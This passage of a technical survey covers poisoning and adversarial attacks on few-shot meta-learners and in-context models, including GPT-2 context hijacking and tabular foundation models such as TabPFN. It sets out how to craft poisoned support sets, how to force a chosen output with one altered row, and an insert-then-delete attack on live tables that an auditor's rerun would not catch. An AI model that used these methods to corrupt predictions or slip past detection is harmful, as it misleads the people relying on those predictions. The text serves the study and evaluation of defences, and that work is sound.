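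The paper concludes that ASP transfers no better than the swap attack, but ASP may in fact transfer worse. In a second set of tests, on ILSVRC, accuracy was 2.8 to 6.1 points lower under the swap attack than under ASP in all four transfer comparisons, and the 95% confidence intervals didn't overlap. Strangely, the swap attack barely harmed the surrogate, the model it was made on, in these tests. With ε = 0.1, it lowered the surrogate's accuracy from 54.1% to 50.9%, but network B's from 45.7% to 35.7%. Testing the swap attack only on the surrogate would therefore have greatly understated the harm it can do to other networks.

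Similar problems arise with models that learn in context, whose adaptation rule is implicit in θ. In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to solve linear regression problems from 40 worked examples. They altered three of the examples to make the model give a wrong answer of their choice. The attacks transferred well between networks of three or six layers that differed only in their random training seed, but transfer became steadily worse as the networks got larger. Knowing a large network's architecture, training recipe and data was therefore not enough to predict how it would respond to poisoned examples.

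How much an attacker needs to know also depends on the goal, and a cruder surrogate can be enough for an attacker who only wants to make the predictions wrong. Anwar's group derived another attack from a formula for a much simpler transformer, one that in effect takes a single gradient step on its examples. The attack made standard transformers' predictions badly wrong, but it didn't produce the specific wrong predictions the attacker had chosen.

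### Four attempts to make the attack transfer

Oldewage's group considered two explanations for the poor transfer. The surrogate and the victim may have different class boundaries, or the attack may overfit to the surrogate or to one particular support set. They tried four fixes.

The first was to relabel the support images with the victim's predictions before optimising on the surrogate, so that the two models would agree more closely. This requires access to those predictions. Relabelling made both attacks stronger on network B, with ASP leaving 19.2% accuracy instead of 28.9%, and the swap attack 21.4% instead of 29.9%. Mismatched boundaries therefore explain part of the poor transfer. They don't explain why ASP loses its lead, since the researchers judged the two-point difference that remained after relabelling insignificant.

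The second fix spent half the steps on an ordinary query attack and started ASP from the result. This should have helped if ASP's only problem was that it settled on a solution that transfers less well than the swap attack's. In the ILSVRC transfer tests, the attack was instead slightly weaker than plain ASP, leaving accuracy higher in all four cases.

Simple CNAPs summarises the whole support set to compute its scales and shifts, so poisoned images may work only alongside the clean images present during optimisation. The third fix was to swap different clean images in and out during the search. With half the support set poisoned, network B's accuracy was still 30.0%, about the same as without the swapping. In a version with more clean images, the attacker could poison only 20% of the set, and network B's accuracy fell only from 55.1% to 51.7%. The researchers gave the attacker no extra data,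 so this version changed both the variety of clean images and the share of poisoned ones, and its failure is weak evidence about variety alone.

The last fix was dropout, which here meant randomly switching off or smoothing the surrogate's scales and shifts during the search so that the attack couldn't rely on their exact values. Three versions left network B at 26.5% to 29.7%, compared with 28.9% without dropout. One might have expected a larger effect, since the victim has no scales or shifts.

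None of these fixes gave ASP a clear lead over the swap attack. The most likely remaining explanation is that ASP depends on the fixed weights of one feature network, which dropout on the scales and shifts does not change. Optimising the images against several separately trained networks would test this. That approach somewhat helped the backdoor attack of Liu, Jia and colleagues.

### Attacking one class whatever the others are

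Sometimes the attacker knows the model but not the task. Tan, Chong and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Adversarial Supports in Few-shot Classifiers Using Self-Similarity and Filtering*, designed their attack on one class for this case. It averages over the unknown companion classes and queries:

max over S′_c in B(S_c) of the average over (R, Q_c) of L(A(θ, S′_c ∪ R), Q_c),

where S_c contains the support images of the target class c, R contains support images from randomly chosen other classes, and Q_c contains random queries from class c. The attacker redraws R and Q_c at every gradient step. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* uses a similar method. At each step, it randomly divides the attacker's own data into samples that should be misclassified, samples that carry the perturbation and samples whose predictions should stay the same.

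Tan's group tested the attack on 5-way 5-shot tasks from miniImageNet and from CUB, a dataset of bird photographs. They allowed changes of up to 12/255 per pixel and made 50 poisoned sets for each target class. In a later paper, Tan and colleagues reduced the limit to 6/255 and then to 3/255, and the models remained about as vulnerable to the poisoned images. Lowering the limit weakened the attack more when the attacker copied the perturbations onto new images of the class.

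An attack can achieve a high average loss and still fail in some tasks. For example, moving the wren prototype to −6 harmed the classification of wrens when the other class was robins, but not when it was owls. An attacker who needs to succeed in every task would maximise the smallest loss over possible companion classes instead of the average.

### Detecting images that agree too well

The poisoned images in such a set classify one another very reliably, so checking their consistency directly makes them look better than clean ones. Tan's detector instead checks whether their agreement survives a filter. It holds out one of the class's K support images, q, and uses the other K − 1, written T, as a small support set. It then classifies q twice, once with T as it is and once after a filter r has cleaned T. The score is the total difference between the two sets of class scores:

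U = ‖h(r(T), q) − h(T, q)‖₁,

where h gives the classifier's raw score for each class. If U is above a threshold, the detector flags the set. The threshold comes from clean support sets, for example by accepting false alarms on 5% of them.

In the prototype example, suppose the attacker has moved all five wren photographs to 20. The held-out photograph then matches the other four exactly. If the filter moves those four back to around 0, the held-out one stays at 20 and its scores change a great deal. With clean photographs, all five start near 0 and the filter changes little.

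The best filter was an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, trained to preserve both the images' pixels and the features the few-shot model extracts. Tan's group measured detection by the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a random poisoned set scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Across three learners, two datasets and two types of attack, the autoencoder scored between 0.942 and 0.999 at the strongest attack settings. Replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbours worked nearly as well.

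Other choices were much less reliable. Reducing the number of possible pixel values gave results between 0.057 and 0.422 for prototypical networks, so clean sets usually looked more suspicious than poisoned ones. Using the predicted label instead of the raw scores lowered the autoencoder's result from 0.999 to 0.451 for a relation network on miniImageNet.

The method needs at least two images per class, so it can't be used in one-shot tasks. It also works less well when only one of the five images is poisoned, though that attack does less harm. More seriously, the attackers in these tests weren't trying to avoid detection. An attacker who knows the detector could maximise the loss minus λU, following the gradient of U through the autoencoder as easily as through the classifier. Anyone evaluating a defence therefore has to add the defence itself as a fifth item on the list of things the attacker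 may know.

### What a white-box result can tell a user

For the same victim and the same permitted set, an attacker who works with stand-ins can never beat the best attacker who knows everything:

L(A(θ, P′ ∪ R), Q) for the P′ found with stand-ins ≤ max over P′ in B(P) of L(A(θ, P′ ∪ R), Q).

The right-hand side is the worst case that a white-box experiment tries to reach. It is relevant to a developer who wants to know whether a model could fail, but it doesn't predict what an outsider would achieve. On CIFAR-100, ASP with full knowledge altered 20% of the support images at ε = 0.05 and lowered accuracy by 46 points. With the same share altered at ε = 0.3, the shuffled version lowered the accuracy of an unfamiliar network by three points. The comparison is rough because shuffling also weakened the attack on the surrogate, but the drops differ by a factor of more than 13, which is large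 enough to allow for considerable error.

A transfer experiment may assume more knowledge of the victim than the term suggests. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) found in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* that supposedly black-box attacks on image classifiers often rely on the victim's training data or its number of classes. Oldewage's transfer attacker likewise had the victim's clean support images and a surrogate with the same training data and type of classifier as network B. A paper that reports a transfer result should state which of these the attacker had.

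Poor transfer also doesn't protect against attacks that don't need gradients. Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, tested such an attack on in-context models that classify network traffic as harmless or malicious. The attacker set a few features to the same extreme value in 10 of the 2,000 context rows and labelled those rows harmless. When malicious traffic had the same extreme values in those features, TabPFN-2.5 classified about 96% of it as harmless.

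## Measuring success after adaptation

Ten altered rows made TabPFN-2.5 classify about 96% of triggered malicious traffic as harmless, and ten altered photographs cut MAML's accuracy by 47 points. These figures can't be compared directly, because the first is the share of chosen inputs that got the attacker's answer and the second is the accuracy lost over whole tasks. A definition of an attack therefore has to specify how success is measured. The measure also needs a baseline, because few-shot learners make many mistakes even without an attack.

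### Accuracy lost on the queries

The basic measure is query accuracy after adaptation. For each test task, the learner adapts to the support set and labels the queries, and the experimenter averages the share of correct labels over all the tasks. Doing this with clean and with corrupted support sets gives two summaries:

absolute drop = clean accuracy − attacked accuracy

relative drop = (clean accuracy − attacked accuracy) / clean accuracy

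Oldewage and colleagues report the relative drop in accuracy, because a surrogate and its victim may start from different accuracies. Using relative rather than absolute drops can change how strong an attack appears. Their attack lowered accuracy from 35.2% to 12.3% on traffic signs and from 90.3% to 68.9% on handwritten digits. The absolute drops are almost the same, at 23 and 21 points, but the relative drops are 65% and 24%.

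Neither formula accounts for chance accuracy, which is 20% in a 5-way task. An attack that lowers accuracy from 100% to 20% and one that lowers it from 60% to 20% both leave the learner at chance, yet the relative drops are 80% and 67%. Dividing the drop by clean accuracy minus chance accuracy gives 100% in both cases, and more than 100% when the attacked learner does worse than chance. If the number of classes varies from task to task, as in META-DATASET, the experimenter has to calculate chance accuracy separately for each task.

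Attackers usually maximise a loss, while papers mostly report accuracy. A higher loss does not always mean lower accuracy, because one query misclassified with extreme confidence can raise the average loss more than ten ordinary mistakes. Both metrics take little compute, so there is little reason to leave one out.

Recall, the share of a class's queries that the model labels correctly, is the natural measure for an attack on one class. When Xu and colleagues let the attacker alter all five images of the target class, recall on MAML fell to around 10%. Overall accuracy would understate such an attack. If recall falls from 70% to 10% on wrens and stays at 70% on the other four species, overall accuracy falls only from 70% to 58%. A paper should also report accuracy on the other classes.

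### Attack success rate

Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, define the attack success rate as the fraction of attacked test inputs on which the attack succeeds. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model's answer differs from the true label, and a targeted attack succeeds if the answer matches the label the attacker chose. They suggest that these definitions work for other kinds of data with minor changes.

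These formulas don't account for the model's errors before the attack. A learner with 63.3% clean accuracy has an untargeted success rate of 36.7% even with a clean support set. The targeted version has a similar flaw if, as seems likely for FLBA, the test inputs include members of the target class.

One remedy is to count only inputs that the model classified correctly without the attack. Nassiri and colleagues do this for their evasion rate, and so does Alparslan (2026), in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, for attacks on single rows. Write F for the share of correct answers that the attack makes wrong, and G for the share of wrong answers that it makes right. Then

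attacked accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − F) + (1 − clean accuracy) × G.

F equals the relative drop if G is zero and is larger otherwise. Suppose accuracy falls from 60% to 45%, a relative drop of 25%. The attack may have spoiled 40% of the correct answers and accidentally repaired 22.5% of the wrong ones. The 40% matters more than the 25% to a user who relied on particular answers.

The drawback of this remedy is that each model gets its own set of test inputs. Alparslan drew 1,480 target rows, of which TabICL classified 1,307 correctly and TabPFN 1,316, and so compares the two models by dataset instead of by row. The drawn rows were balanced between the classes, but both models made more mistakes on the rarer class, so the rows counted for each model were unbalanced.

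Evaluations of targeted attacks and backdoors should also report the model's accuracy on clean inputs. Fendley and colleagues generalise this to a clean performance metric, such as a standard summary score for a text summariser. They also recommend plotting attack success and clean performance against the share of poisoned data. Liu and colleagues found a steep trade-off between success and clean performance when they tested earlier backdoor attacks on few-shot learners. If a paper reports its best success rate at one poisoning budget and its best clean accuracy at another, the two figures do not describe the same attack.

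### New tasks with clean support sets

For a meta-training attack, the damage is the average over new tasks of

L(A(θ′, S), Q) − L(A(θ, S), Q),

where S and Q are clean, θ comes from clean meta-training and θ′ from the corrupted run. The tasks should use classes that neither run has seen. Chen and colleagues show why. After their attack on mini-ImageNet and 500 steps of clean adaptation, the model scored about 60% on tasks built from meta-training classes but only about 50% on tasks with new classes. An experimenter who tested only the familiar classes would have overstated the accuracy that future users could expect by ten points.

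A paper on a meta-training attack should report the number of shots, the number of adaptation steps, and the attack's persistence, which is how well the attack survives later changes to the model. Fendley and colleagues define persistence as ASR(δ(M)), the success rate of the poisoned model M after some change δ, such as fine-tuning on clean data or a defence. Tests on a meta-learner should separately vary further clean meta-training, which changes θ′ for everyone, and longer clean adaptation, which changes φ for one user.

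The definition also lacks a baseline. In a 5-way task, a success rate of 20% after long clean training may only mean that the model is guessing, so the experimenter should give an unattacked model the same later training and subtract its success rate.

The amount of training after the attack is also hard to compare across experiments. Chen's backdoor seemed to fade faster on Omniglot than on mini-ImageNet. But after the attack, the honest participants ran about three times as many episodes as the attacker had on Omniglot, and only a fifth as many on mini-ImageNet. This may explain part of the difference in persistence, although episodes are a rough measure of training because the attacker trained for longer within each Omniglot episode.

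### Controls

Accuracy can fall after an attack for reasons that have little to do with the attacker's method, so each control below repeats the experiment with one component removed or replaced.

| Control | What the experimenter runs | What it separates from the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat run | the same pipeline with no alteration | randomness in the model or its adaptation |
| Random change | noise of equal size on the same examples | sensitivity to any disturbance |
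| True label | the same added or replaced example, correctly labelled | the effect of changing the set at all |
| Trigger alone | triggered queries with clean support and clean θ | a trigger that confuses any model |
| Fresh initialisation | the same adaptation from random parameters | what the learner could do without meta-training |
| Unseen queries | queries the attacker never optimised on | overfitting to the seed query set |
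| Removal | meta-training without the corrupted tasks | the loss of the genuine tasks they replaced |

A repeat run takes the least compute of these checks. Nassiri and colleagues classify each unchanged row twice and record how often the two answers agree. If a model changes 3% of its answers between identical runs, a 3% change under attack is not evidence that the attack worked. For a model that reads its support examples in sequence, a repeat run should also shuffle their order.

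For the random change, they define

Gap = evasion rate − random-noise rate,

with the same budget ε for both. "Equal size" needs some care here. Their noise takes any value between −ε and ε with equal probability, so the average change to a feature is half the budget. An optimised attack that moves by the sign of the gradient tends to push most features all the way to the limit. A stricter control would change every feature by exactly ε, up or down at random. The noise should also go on the same examples that the attack altered. Xu's noise control, for instance, used randomly chosen photographs, so the difference between noise and attack includes the benefit of choosing the photographs well.

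The true-label control suits attacks that insert or replace examples. When Alparslan adds a wrongly labelled copy of a row to a model's context, the control adds the same copy with its true label, so any difference in results comes from the label.

Comparison with a fresh initialisation measures how much of the benefit of meta-training the attack has destroyed. Xu and colleagues ran MAML's adaptation from random parameters on the same tasks. With one adaptation step on miniImageNet, this gave 23.4% accuracy, against 63.3% from MAML's meta-trained starting point, an advantage of about 40 points for MAML. Altering one photograph removed 38% of that advantage, and altering ten removed 118%, leaving accuracy lower than with random parameters.

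They conclude that ten altered photographs make MAML about as bad as a random start, or worse. Their figures support this only for miniImageNet. On Omniglot, the random start reached 46.6% accuracy with one adaptation step and 54.4% with ten, while MAML under attack reached 61.4% and 62.4%. The random start is also a weak baseline, because a user without a meta-learner would train for more than a few steps or put a simple classifier on top of a public network's features. A fair comparison would use the best of these alternatives.

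Oldewage's group kept unseen queries apart from the seed set, but duplicate rows in a dataset can undermine this separation. Nassiri and colleagues found that 722,725 of the 1,772,641 rows in one collection of network traffic were duplicates, and removed them before drawing any data. Otherwise, a supposedly new query could have been an exact copy of a row that the model had adapted to or that the attacker had optimised on.

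The removal control applies to meta-training attacks that replace genuine tasks, and it repeats meta-training on only the genuine tasks that remain. If the attacker replaces every practice task about water birds, the new model may do badly on ducks simply because it never trained on any. The control shows how much of the damage comes from that gap. It requires another full training run, as does the repeat run, which for these attacks means clean meta-training with a different random seed. The extra computation may explain why good evidence on meta-training attacks is scarce.

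### Which tasks, and how many

Leaving out tasks changes the result. Without Xu's 55% filter, one-step MAML averaged 58.8% on miniImageNet, and with it 63.3%.

A filter of this kind can also exaggerate an attack's damage if the experimenter uses the same queries to choose the tasks and to measure the drop in accuracy. With 75 queries per task, chance alone moves a measured accuracy of 60% by about six points in either direction. The filter favours tasks on which chance raised the learner's score. An attack that reshuffles the answers removes this gain along with the learner's real accuracy, so the measured drop includes both. Random noise that leaves most answers unchanged also preserves most of the gain, so the noise control doesn't reveal the problem. Choosing tasks with one set of queries and measuring the drop with another solves it.

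Alparslan is more open about exclusions, stating that the study collected 32 datasets and dropped the two on which at least one model performed poorly without an attack. Oldewage and colleagues say they excluded four datasets because the test splits were too small for a fair assessment, although the paper still includes results for one of them, the traffic signs. This reason doesn't depend on how the attack turned out. But they also report that the attack cut accuracy on the seed queries to about zero on those datasets, so the results on the remaining ones may slightly understate the attack's strength.

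The number of tasks determines how precise the average is. The usual 95% interval is the mean ± 1.96σ/√T, where σ is the standard deviation of accuracy across T tasks. With a typical σ of 10 points, the interval is ±3.1 points for the 40 episodes that Chen and colleagues used, ±2.0 for Xu's 100 tasks and ±0.8 for 600 tasks, a common choice in few-shot papers. Two of Chen's held-out success rates on mini-ImageNet were 55% and 50%, but this difference means little because two averages over 40 episodes can easily differ by four points through chance. More episodes would narrow the interval, but they wouldn't show how much results vary between poisoned training runs.

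Even a narrow confidence interval can mislead if many tasks reuse the same images. *Oops, I Sampled it Again* (Lafargue, Smith et al., 2024) points out that this usually happens because experimenters draw each task from the whole test set. One texture dataset has 840 test images. A 5-way 5-shot task with 15 queries per class uses 100 of them, so 600 tasks use each image about 71 times on average. One method's accuracy was 79.6% ± 0.5 when tasks were sampled this way, and 84.0% ± 4.5 when each image could appear only once. The narrow interval describes only what would happen with new tasks drawn from the same 840 images, so a claim that an attack works on textures in general needs the wide one, which describes what would happen with new images.

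Their partial remedy is a paired test, which compares two methods on identical tasks and looks at the difference in each. Some tasks are hard for every method, and subtracting removes much of that shared difficulty:

Var(a − b) = Var(a) + Var(b) − 2 Cov(a, b).

On one set of traffic-sign tasks, the accuracies of two methods had a correlation of 0.675. If clean and attacked accuracy were equally correlated, and each had a standard deviation of 10 points, pairing the results by task would shrink the confidence interval for the drop in accuracy over 100 tasks from ±2.8 points to ±1.6. Paired comparisons suit attack experiments well because the experimenter can run the same task with and without the corruption. The correlation may be lower under a strong attack, which can make easy and hard tasks fail alike.

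A precise average is a poor guide to accuracy on a single task, and the biologist has only one. In one experiment with 500 tasks, *Worst Case Matters for Few-Shot Recognition* found a mean accuracy of 69.0%, with an interval from 68.1% to 69.9%, but an accuracy of only 37.3% on the worst task. The paper also reports the average accuracy on the ten worst tasks. When accuracies follow a bell curve, the mean minus three standard deviations is a good estimate of the worst case, and here it gives about 38%. If an attack greatly lowers accuracy on only some tasks, the accuracies would probably not follow a bell curve, so the experimenter should report the worst tasks directly.

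*On Hard Episodes in Meta-Learning* (2021) found a gap of about 50 points in accuracy between the hardest and easiest tasks on the standard image benchmarks, and the learner with the best average wasn't always the best on the hard tasks. For an attack, the most useful figure to report alongside the average drop in accuracy may be the spread of the drops across tasks, because an average drop of 15 points could mean that every task lost 15 points, or that a quarter of them lost 60 and the rest lost nothing.

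Natural variation also makes it hard to recognise an attack from one result. Agarwal and colleagues found that MAML, given five random images per class, averaged 43.6% accuracy on FC100, a difficult benchmark of small images, with a standard deviation of 7.6 points. A user who got 36%, one standard deviation below the average, would have little reason to suspect an attack.

### A learner small enough to work by hand

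All of these measures can be computed exactly for a very simple learner. Each task has a single true value, which the learner has to estimate. There are 100 meta-training tasks, half with the value +1 and half with −1, and θ is the mean of the task means, which is 0. For a new task, the learner sees K labels and answers

φ = (5θ + sum of the K labels) / (5 + K).

It treats θ as if it were five extra labels. Suppose for now that the labels have no noise, so each one equals the task's true value v. The squared error is then

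(5 / (5 + K))² (v − θ)².

With K = 5 and θ = 0, a task with the value +1 gets the answer 0.5, and the error is 0.25. A task with the value −1 has the same error.

In the support-set attack, the attacker moves one label by 2 in the harmful direction. For v = 1, the five labels then add up to 3 instead of 5, so the answer is 0.3 and the error is 0.49. As a control, a random change of the same size moves the label in the helpful direction half the time, which gives an answer of 0.7 and an error of 0.09. The average error under random changes is 0.29. The attack raises the error by 0.24, from 0.25 to 0.49, and 0.20 of that increase comes from choosing the direction.

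In the meta-training attack, the attacker moves five of the 100 training tasks by −20, which shifts θ to −1. A user with clean labels and a true value of +1 then gets the answer 0, an error of 1. A user whose true value is −1 gets −1, with no error. If both kinds of task are equally common, the average error is 0.50.

The table gives the average errors for five and for 20 labels. In the last column, the meta-training attacker can only move each of the five tasks by −2.

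| K | No attack | One support label moved by 2 | Five training tasks moved by −20 | Five training tasks moved by −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.2525 |
| 20 | 0.04 | 0.0784 | 0.08 | 0.0404 |

More labels greatly reduce the absolute damage but not the relative damage. The support-set attack adds 0.24 to the error when K is 5 and less than 0.04 when K is 20. At either K, moving one label multiplies the error by 1.96, and the stronger meta-training attack doubles it. Reporting only the absolute increase would therefore suggest that 20 labels nearly solve the problem, while reporting only the ratio would hide the improvement.

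The constant ratio depends on the attacker moving only one label, whatever the value of K, and on the labels having no noise. If the attacker could move a fifth of the labels, or four out of 20, the error at K = 20 would be 0.2704, almost seven times the clean error. If the new task's labels had random errors with a variance of 5, the clean error would be 0.50 at K = 5 and 0.20 at K = 20. Moving one label would raise these to 0.74 and 0.238, increases of 48% and 19%, so the relative damage would also shrink as K grows.

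Noise also gives the learner a reason to use θ, because without noise the average of the labels would always be exactly right. With noise, a learner that ignores θ and averages five labels, which is the equivalent of a fresh initialisation here, has an error of 1.0. After the stronger meta-training attack, the average error is 0.75, so the corrupted meta-learner is still better on average than starting from scratch. But users whose true value is +1 have an error of 1.25 and would do better without it, while those with −1 have an error of only 0.25.

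A meta-training attack can help some tasks while it harms others, and the average error doesn't show this. In the noiseless version, the error quadruples for half the users and falls to zero for the other half. If nine in ten users had tasks with the value −1, the same attack would lower the average error from 0.25 to 0.10, which would look like an improvement. In the regression setting of Kong and colleagues, if only 1% of new tasks use the candidate that the attacker targets, even a large error on that candidate barely changes the average. This is a good reason for their theorem to bound the error for each candidate separately.

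Further meta-training on clean tasks reduces the damage to θ. If the developer adds 100 clean tasks, again half +1 and half −1, θ moves from −1 to −0.5. At K = 5, without noise, the average error falls from 0.50 to 0.3125, which removes three quarters of the increase caused by the attack. Users with the value +1 still have an error of 0.5625, more than twice what they had before the attack.

Which of the two attacks does more damage depends on their budgets. With moves of −20, the meta-training attack does slightly more damage than the support-set attack at both values of K. With moves of −2, it does almost none. The two do equal damage when the meta-training attacker can move each of the five tasks by 19.6. Smaller moves can also be harder for a developer to notice. If the attacker chooses five tasks with the value +1 and moves them by −2, they become −1 and look exactly like genuine tasks.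 Moving them by −20 would make them −19, which would be obvious.

The number of victims can reverse the ranking of the attacks again. The support-set attack adds 0.24 to one user's error. If 1,000 users adapt the same corrupted θ, half with each value, the attack that moved five tasks by −20 adds 250 to their combined error, even though 500 of them now get perfect answers.

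## Models that adapt by reading examples in their context

Like the small learner in the last example, tabular foundation models use new labels to make predictions without changing their parameters. A model such as TabPFN or TabICL receives a table of labelled rows as context, for example a bank's past credit applications and their outcomes, and a new row without a label. It predicts the missing label from this context in one pass through the network, so anyone who can write to the table can change the model's predictions.

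### What carries over and what changes

The context is the support set S, the network's internal state after processing S is φ, and pretraining is meta-training. Developers pretrain these models mostly on synthetic tables, which a program generates by drawing random causal models and sampling rows from them. Each table is one practice task.

| Part of the definition | Few-shot image learner | Tabular foundation model |
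|---|---|---|
| Meta-training data D | practice tasks built from labelled photographs | mostly synthetic tables from a generator |
| Support set S | 25 labelled photographs | hundreds or thousands of labelled rows |
| Adaptation A | gradient steps, averaging or a forward pass | a forward pass |
| One example's share of S | 4% | 0.05% of a 2,000-row context |
| Balance between classes | usually K examples of each | whatever the table contains |

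The formula for a support-set attack stays the same, but one example is a far smaller share of a table with 2,000 rows than of a set of 25 photographs. Relabelling one row also doesn't make the class counts look wrong, since nobody expects a table to hold equal numbers of approved and rejected applications.

The timing of the attack changes more. Alparslan distinguishes a frozen context, which the operator fixes once and reuses, from a live one, which the model reads from a table that people are still editing. An attacker has to corrupt a frozen context beforehand, as with the biologist's 25 photographs. With a live context, the attacker can wait until the row to be predicted is known, insert a poisoned row, let the model answer and then delete the poisoned row. An auditor who reruns the prediction the next day gets the correct answer, because S is clean again.

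Live contexts arise when a database runs the model directly on one of its own tables, a software agent assembles the context in response to a request, or a retrieval step picks the most similar rows from a larger pool. Retrieval may help the attacker, because a copy of the row to be predicted is certain to be among the most similar rows. The copy also has fewer genuine rows to outweigh, although those are the most relevant ones.

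When the context is live, an attacker can choose a different S′ after seeing each query. As shown earlier, a success rate measured this way can be higher than any single corrupted support set would achieve. Assuming that the attacker sees the query first was pessimistic for the biologist's photographs, but it is realistic for a live table.

The timing also makes the context hard to classify legally. Under the EU's AI Act, training data are what a developer fits a model's parameters to, while input data are what the system works from when it produces an output. A context arrives with the input and isn't used to fit parameters, yet the model learns the task from it. Alparslan leaves the legal question open and classifies the attack as targeted poisoning in NIST's taxonomy, treating the context as the training data.

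### One altered row in a linear predictor

The simplest in-context predictor is

ŷ = (1/n) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x_q), summing over the n context rows.

The dot product xᵢ · x_q is large when the context row xᵢ resembles the query x_q, so similar rows have more weight in the prediction. MAML gives the same predictor if the model is linear, its initial parameters θ are zero, and adaptation takes one gradient step of size 1 on half the average squared error.

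Suppose the attacker changes the label of row j by Δ. The prediction changes by Δ (xⱼ · x_q)/n, so to force the output t the attacker needs

Δ = n (t − ŷ) / (xⱼ · x_q).

With n = 10, ŷ = 0.8 and xⱼ · x_q = 2, forcing the output −5 requires a label change of Δ = 10 × (−5.8)/2 = −29. The attacker can force any output by changing one label, as long as the dot product isn't zero. But if the permitted set limits the change in the label to 1, the attacker can move the prediction by at most 0.2.

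The weakness remains with a longer context, but the attacker needs a more extreme false label, because Δ grows in proportion to n and would reach −2,900 with 1,000 rows. The false label also changes the predictions for other queries. The prediction for a query whose dot product with row j is 1 would move by −2.9, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden would have to choose a row that resembles the target but few other queries.

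The attacker can change the features instead. Adding a vector v to xⱼ moves the prediction by yⱼ (v · x_q)/n. If yⱼ is 1, the attacker needs v · x_q = −58, and the shortest such v points in the opposite direction to x_q.

### From the linear predictor to transformers

Anwar and colleagues prove a general version for a transformer with a single attention layer and no softmax. They train it on noiseless linear regression tasks from a particular starting point. Its prediction is (1/M) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · W x_q), where M is the number of examples and W is a matrix the network has learned. For any prompt and any target value t, the attacker can replace any one example and make the network output exactly t. One way is to draw new features at random from the normal distribution that the training tasks used and then give them the label

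y′ = [M t − Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · W x_q)] / (x′ · W x_q), where the sum covers the untouched examples.

The other way is to fix any non-zero label and solve for the features. Both work with probability one at every stage of training.

The attacker in this theorem must know W, all the other examples and the query before choosing its perturbation. Anwar's group describes the perturbation as very minimal, which is true of the number of examples but not of the size of their values. Either the features or the label can look ordinary, but the other may have to be as extreme as the −29 above. The group attributes the weakness to the learning algorithm, which cannot detect and discard outliers. Ordinary least squares has a similar problem because its predictions are also linear in the labels.

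Standard GPT-2-style transformers are harder to analyse, so the researchers attacked them with 100 steps of gradient descent. The networks mostly had eight layers and solved regression problems with 20 features from 40 examples. Changing the features of one example could bring the output close to the attacker's target, but changing only labels usually took several examples. Deeper networks were not consistently more robust. A longer context helped when the attacker could alter a fixed number of examples, but not when the attacker could alter a fixed share.

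Adversarial training worked surprisingly well. At each step, the researchers altered one or three examples in every prompt to mislead the current network, then trained it to answer correctly anyway. Networks trained on three altered examples also held up well against seven. The training took only 100,000 extra steps after 500,000 ordinary ones, and using altered prompts from the start gave little further benefit. Training against altered features hardly reduced accuracy on clean prompts, while training against altered labels reduced it moderately. This method meta-trains against a support-set attack, which Goldblum's adversarial querying does not do. But linear regression is a simple task, and Anwar's group advises caution in extending the result.

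Factually correct examples can also mislead models. In *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-2 models to complete "Rafael Nadal's best sport is". With no other context, the models answered tennis. After two copies of a true sentence about Nadal not being good at basketball, the 12-layer model answered basketball. The 24-layer model needed eight copies to make the same error, and the 36-layer model needed 11.

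In their formal version, the attacker takes the query, moves it onto the boundary between the two classes, and gives it the opposite label. This is the limiting case of a correctly labelled example that lies just across the boundary. They analyse a transformer with L linear layers as L steps of gradient descent and find that deeper ones are more robust because they take smaller steps, which reduces the harm from misleading examples. Anwar's finding on depth is different, but so is the setting. Here the context contains only misleading examples, and only what the model memorised in training counteracts them, whereas Anwar's attacker has to outweigh genuine examples.

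### A wrong copy of the row to be predicted

In classification, an attacker can only change a label to the wrong class, not to a number like −29. Alparslan tested how much damage such labels can do to two current models, TabICLv2 and TabPFN-3.5, on 30 public two-class datasets. The attacker wants a wrong prediction for one row and knows its feature values, perhaps from having submitted it. Without access to the model, the attacker overwrites one to five random context rows with exact copies of that row, all with the wrong label. The contexts had 432 to 2,400 rows, so five copies made up at most 1.2% of the context.

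The table shows the share of previously correct predictions that became wrong, averaged over the datasets.

| Copies with the wrong label | TabICL | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 65% |
| 2 | 79% | 90% |
| 3 | 94% | 97% |
| 4 | 97% | 99% |
| 5 | 99% | 99% |

The true-label control shows that the wrong label, not the presence of a copy, causes the errors. Across all datasets, models and budgets, copies with the correct label turned only one correct prediction into a wrong one. A single correctly labelled copy also fixed 79% of TabICL's existing mistakes and 84% of TabPFN's. The attack changed the area under the ROC curve on the other test rows by at most 0.001 on average, and by no more than about 0.010 on any dataset, so an operator who monitors overall performance would miss it.

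The results behind these averages vary widely by dataset and model. One copy flipped none of either model's predictions on a dataset of pulsar measurements, but all of them on a dataset of ozone levels. On a simulated robot-arm dataset, puma8NH, two copies flipped every TabPFN prediction but only 2% of TabICL's, which mostly did not flip until the fourth and fifth copies. The attacker chooses the number of copies, so overcoming this resistance takes only a few more rows.

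Conventional models that Alparslan trained on the same poisoned rows were also vulnerable. One mislabeled copy flipped 98.7% of a random forest's predictions, 52% of CatBoost's (CatBoost combines many small decision trees), and 1.8% of a logistic regression's. Each tree in a standard random forest trains on a random resample that contains any given row about 63% of the time. A fully grown tree trained on the copy will usually repeat its label, so a clear majority of trees vote for the wrong class. Logistic regression fits one set of weights to all the rows, so a single row has little effect, but it was also the least accurate model before the attack. Alparslan selected the datasets for the foundation models' performance, so the percentages aren't a general ranking of the model types. They do show that following a false label isn't unique to in-context learning.

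### Why a model should believe a false row

Alparslan argues that the models infer soundly from forged evidence. Suppose the genuine rows make the wrong class 5% likely for the target row, and the model has learned from its pretraining tables that 1% of labels are errors. One exact copy of the target row with the wrong label multiplies the odds of the wrong class by 0.99/0.01 = 99. The odds rise from 0.053 to 5.2, a probability of 84%, so the prediction flips. If the model expects 10% of labels to be errors, the factor is 9 and the probability rises only to 32%. The attacker then needs a second copy, which raises it to 81%.

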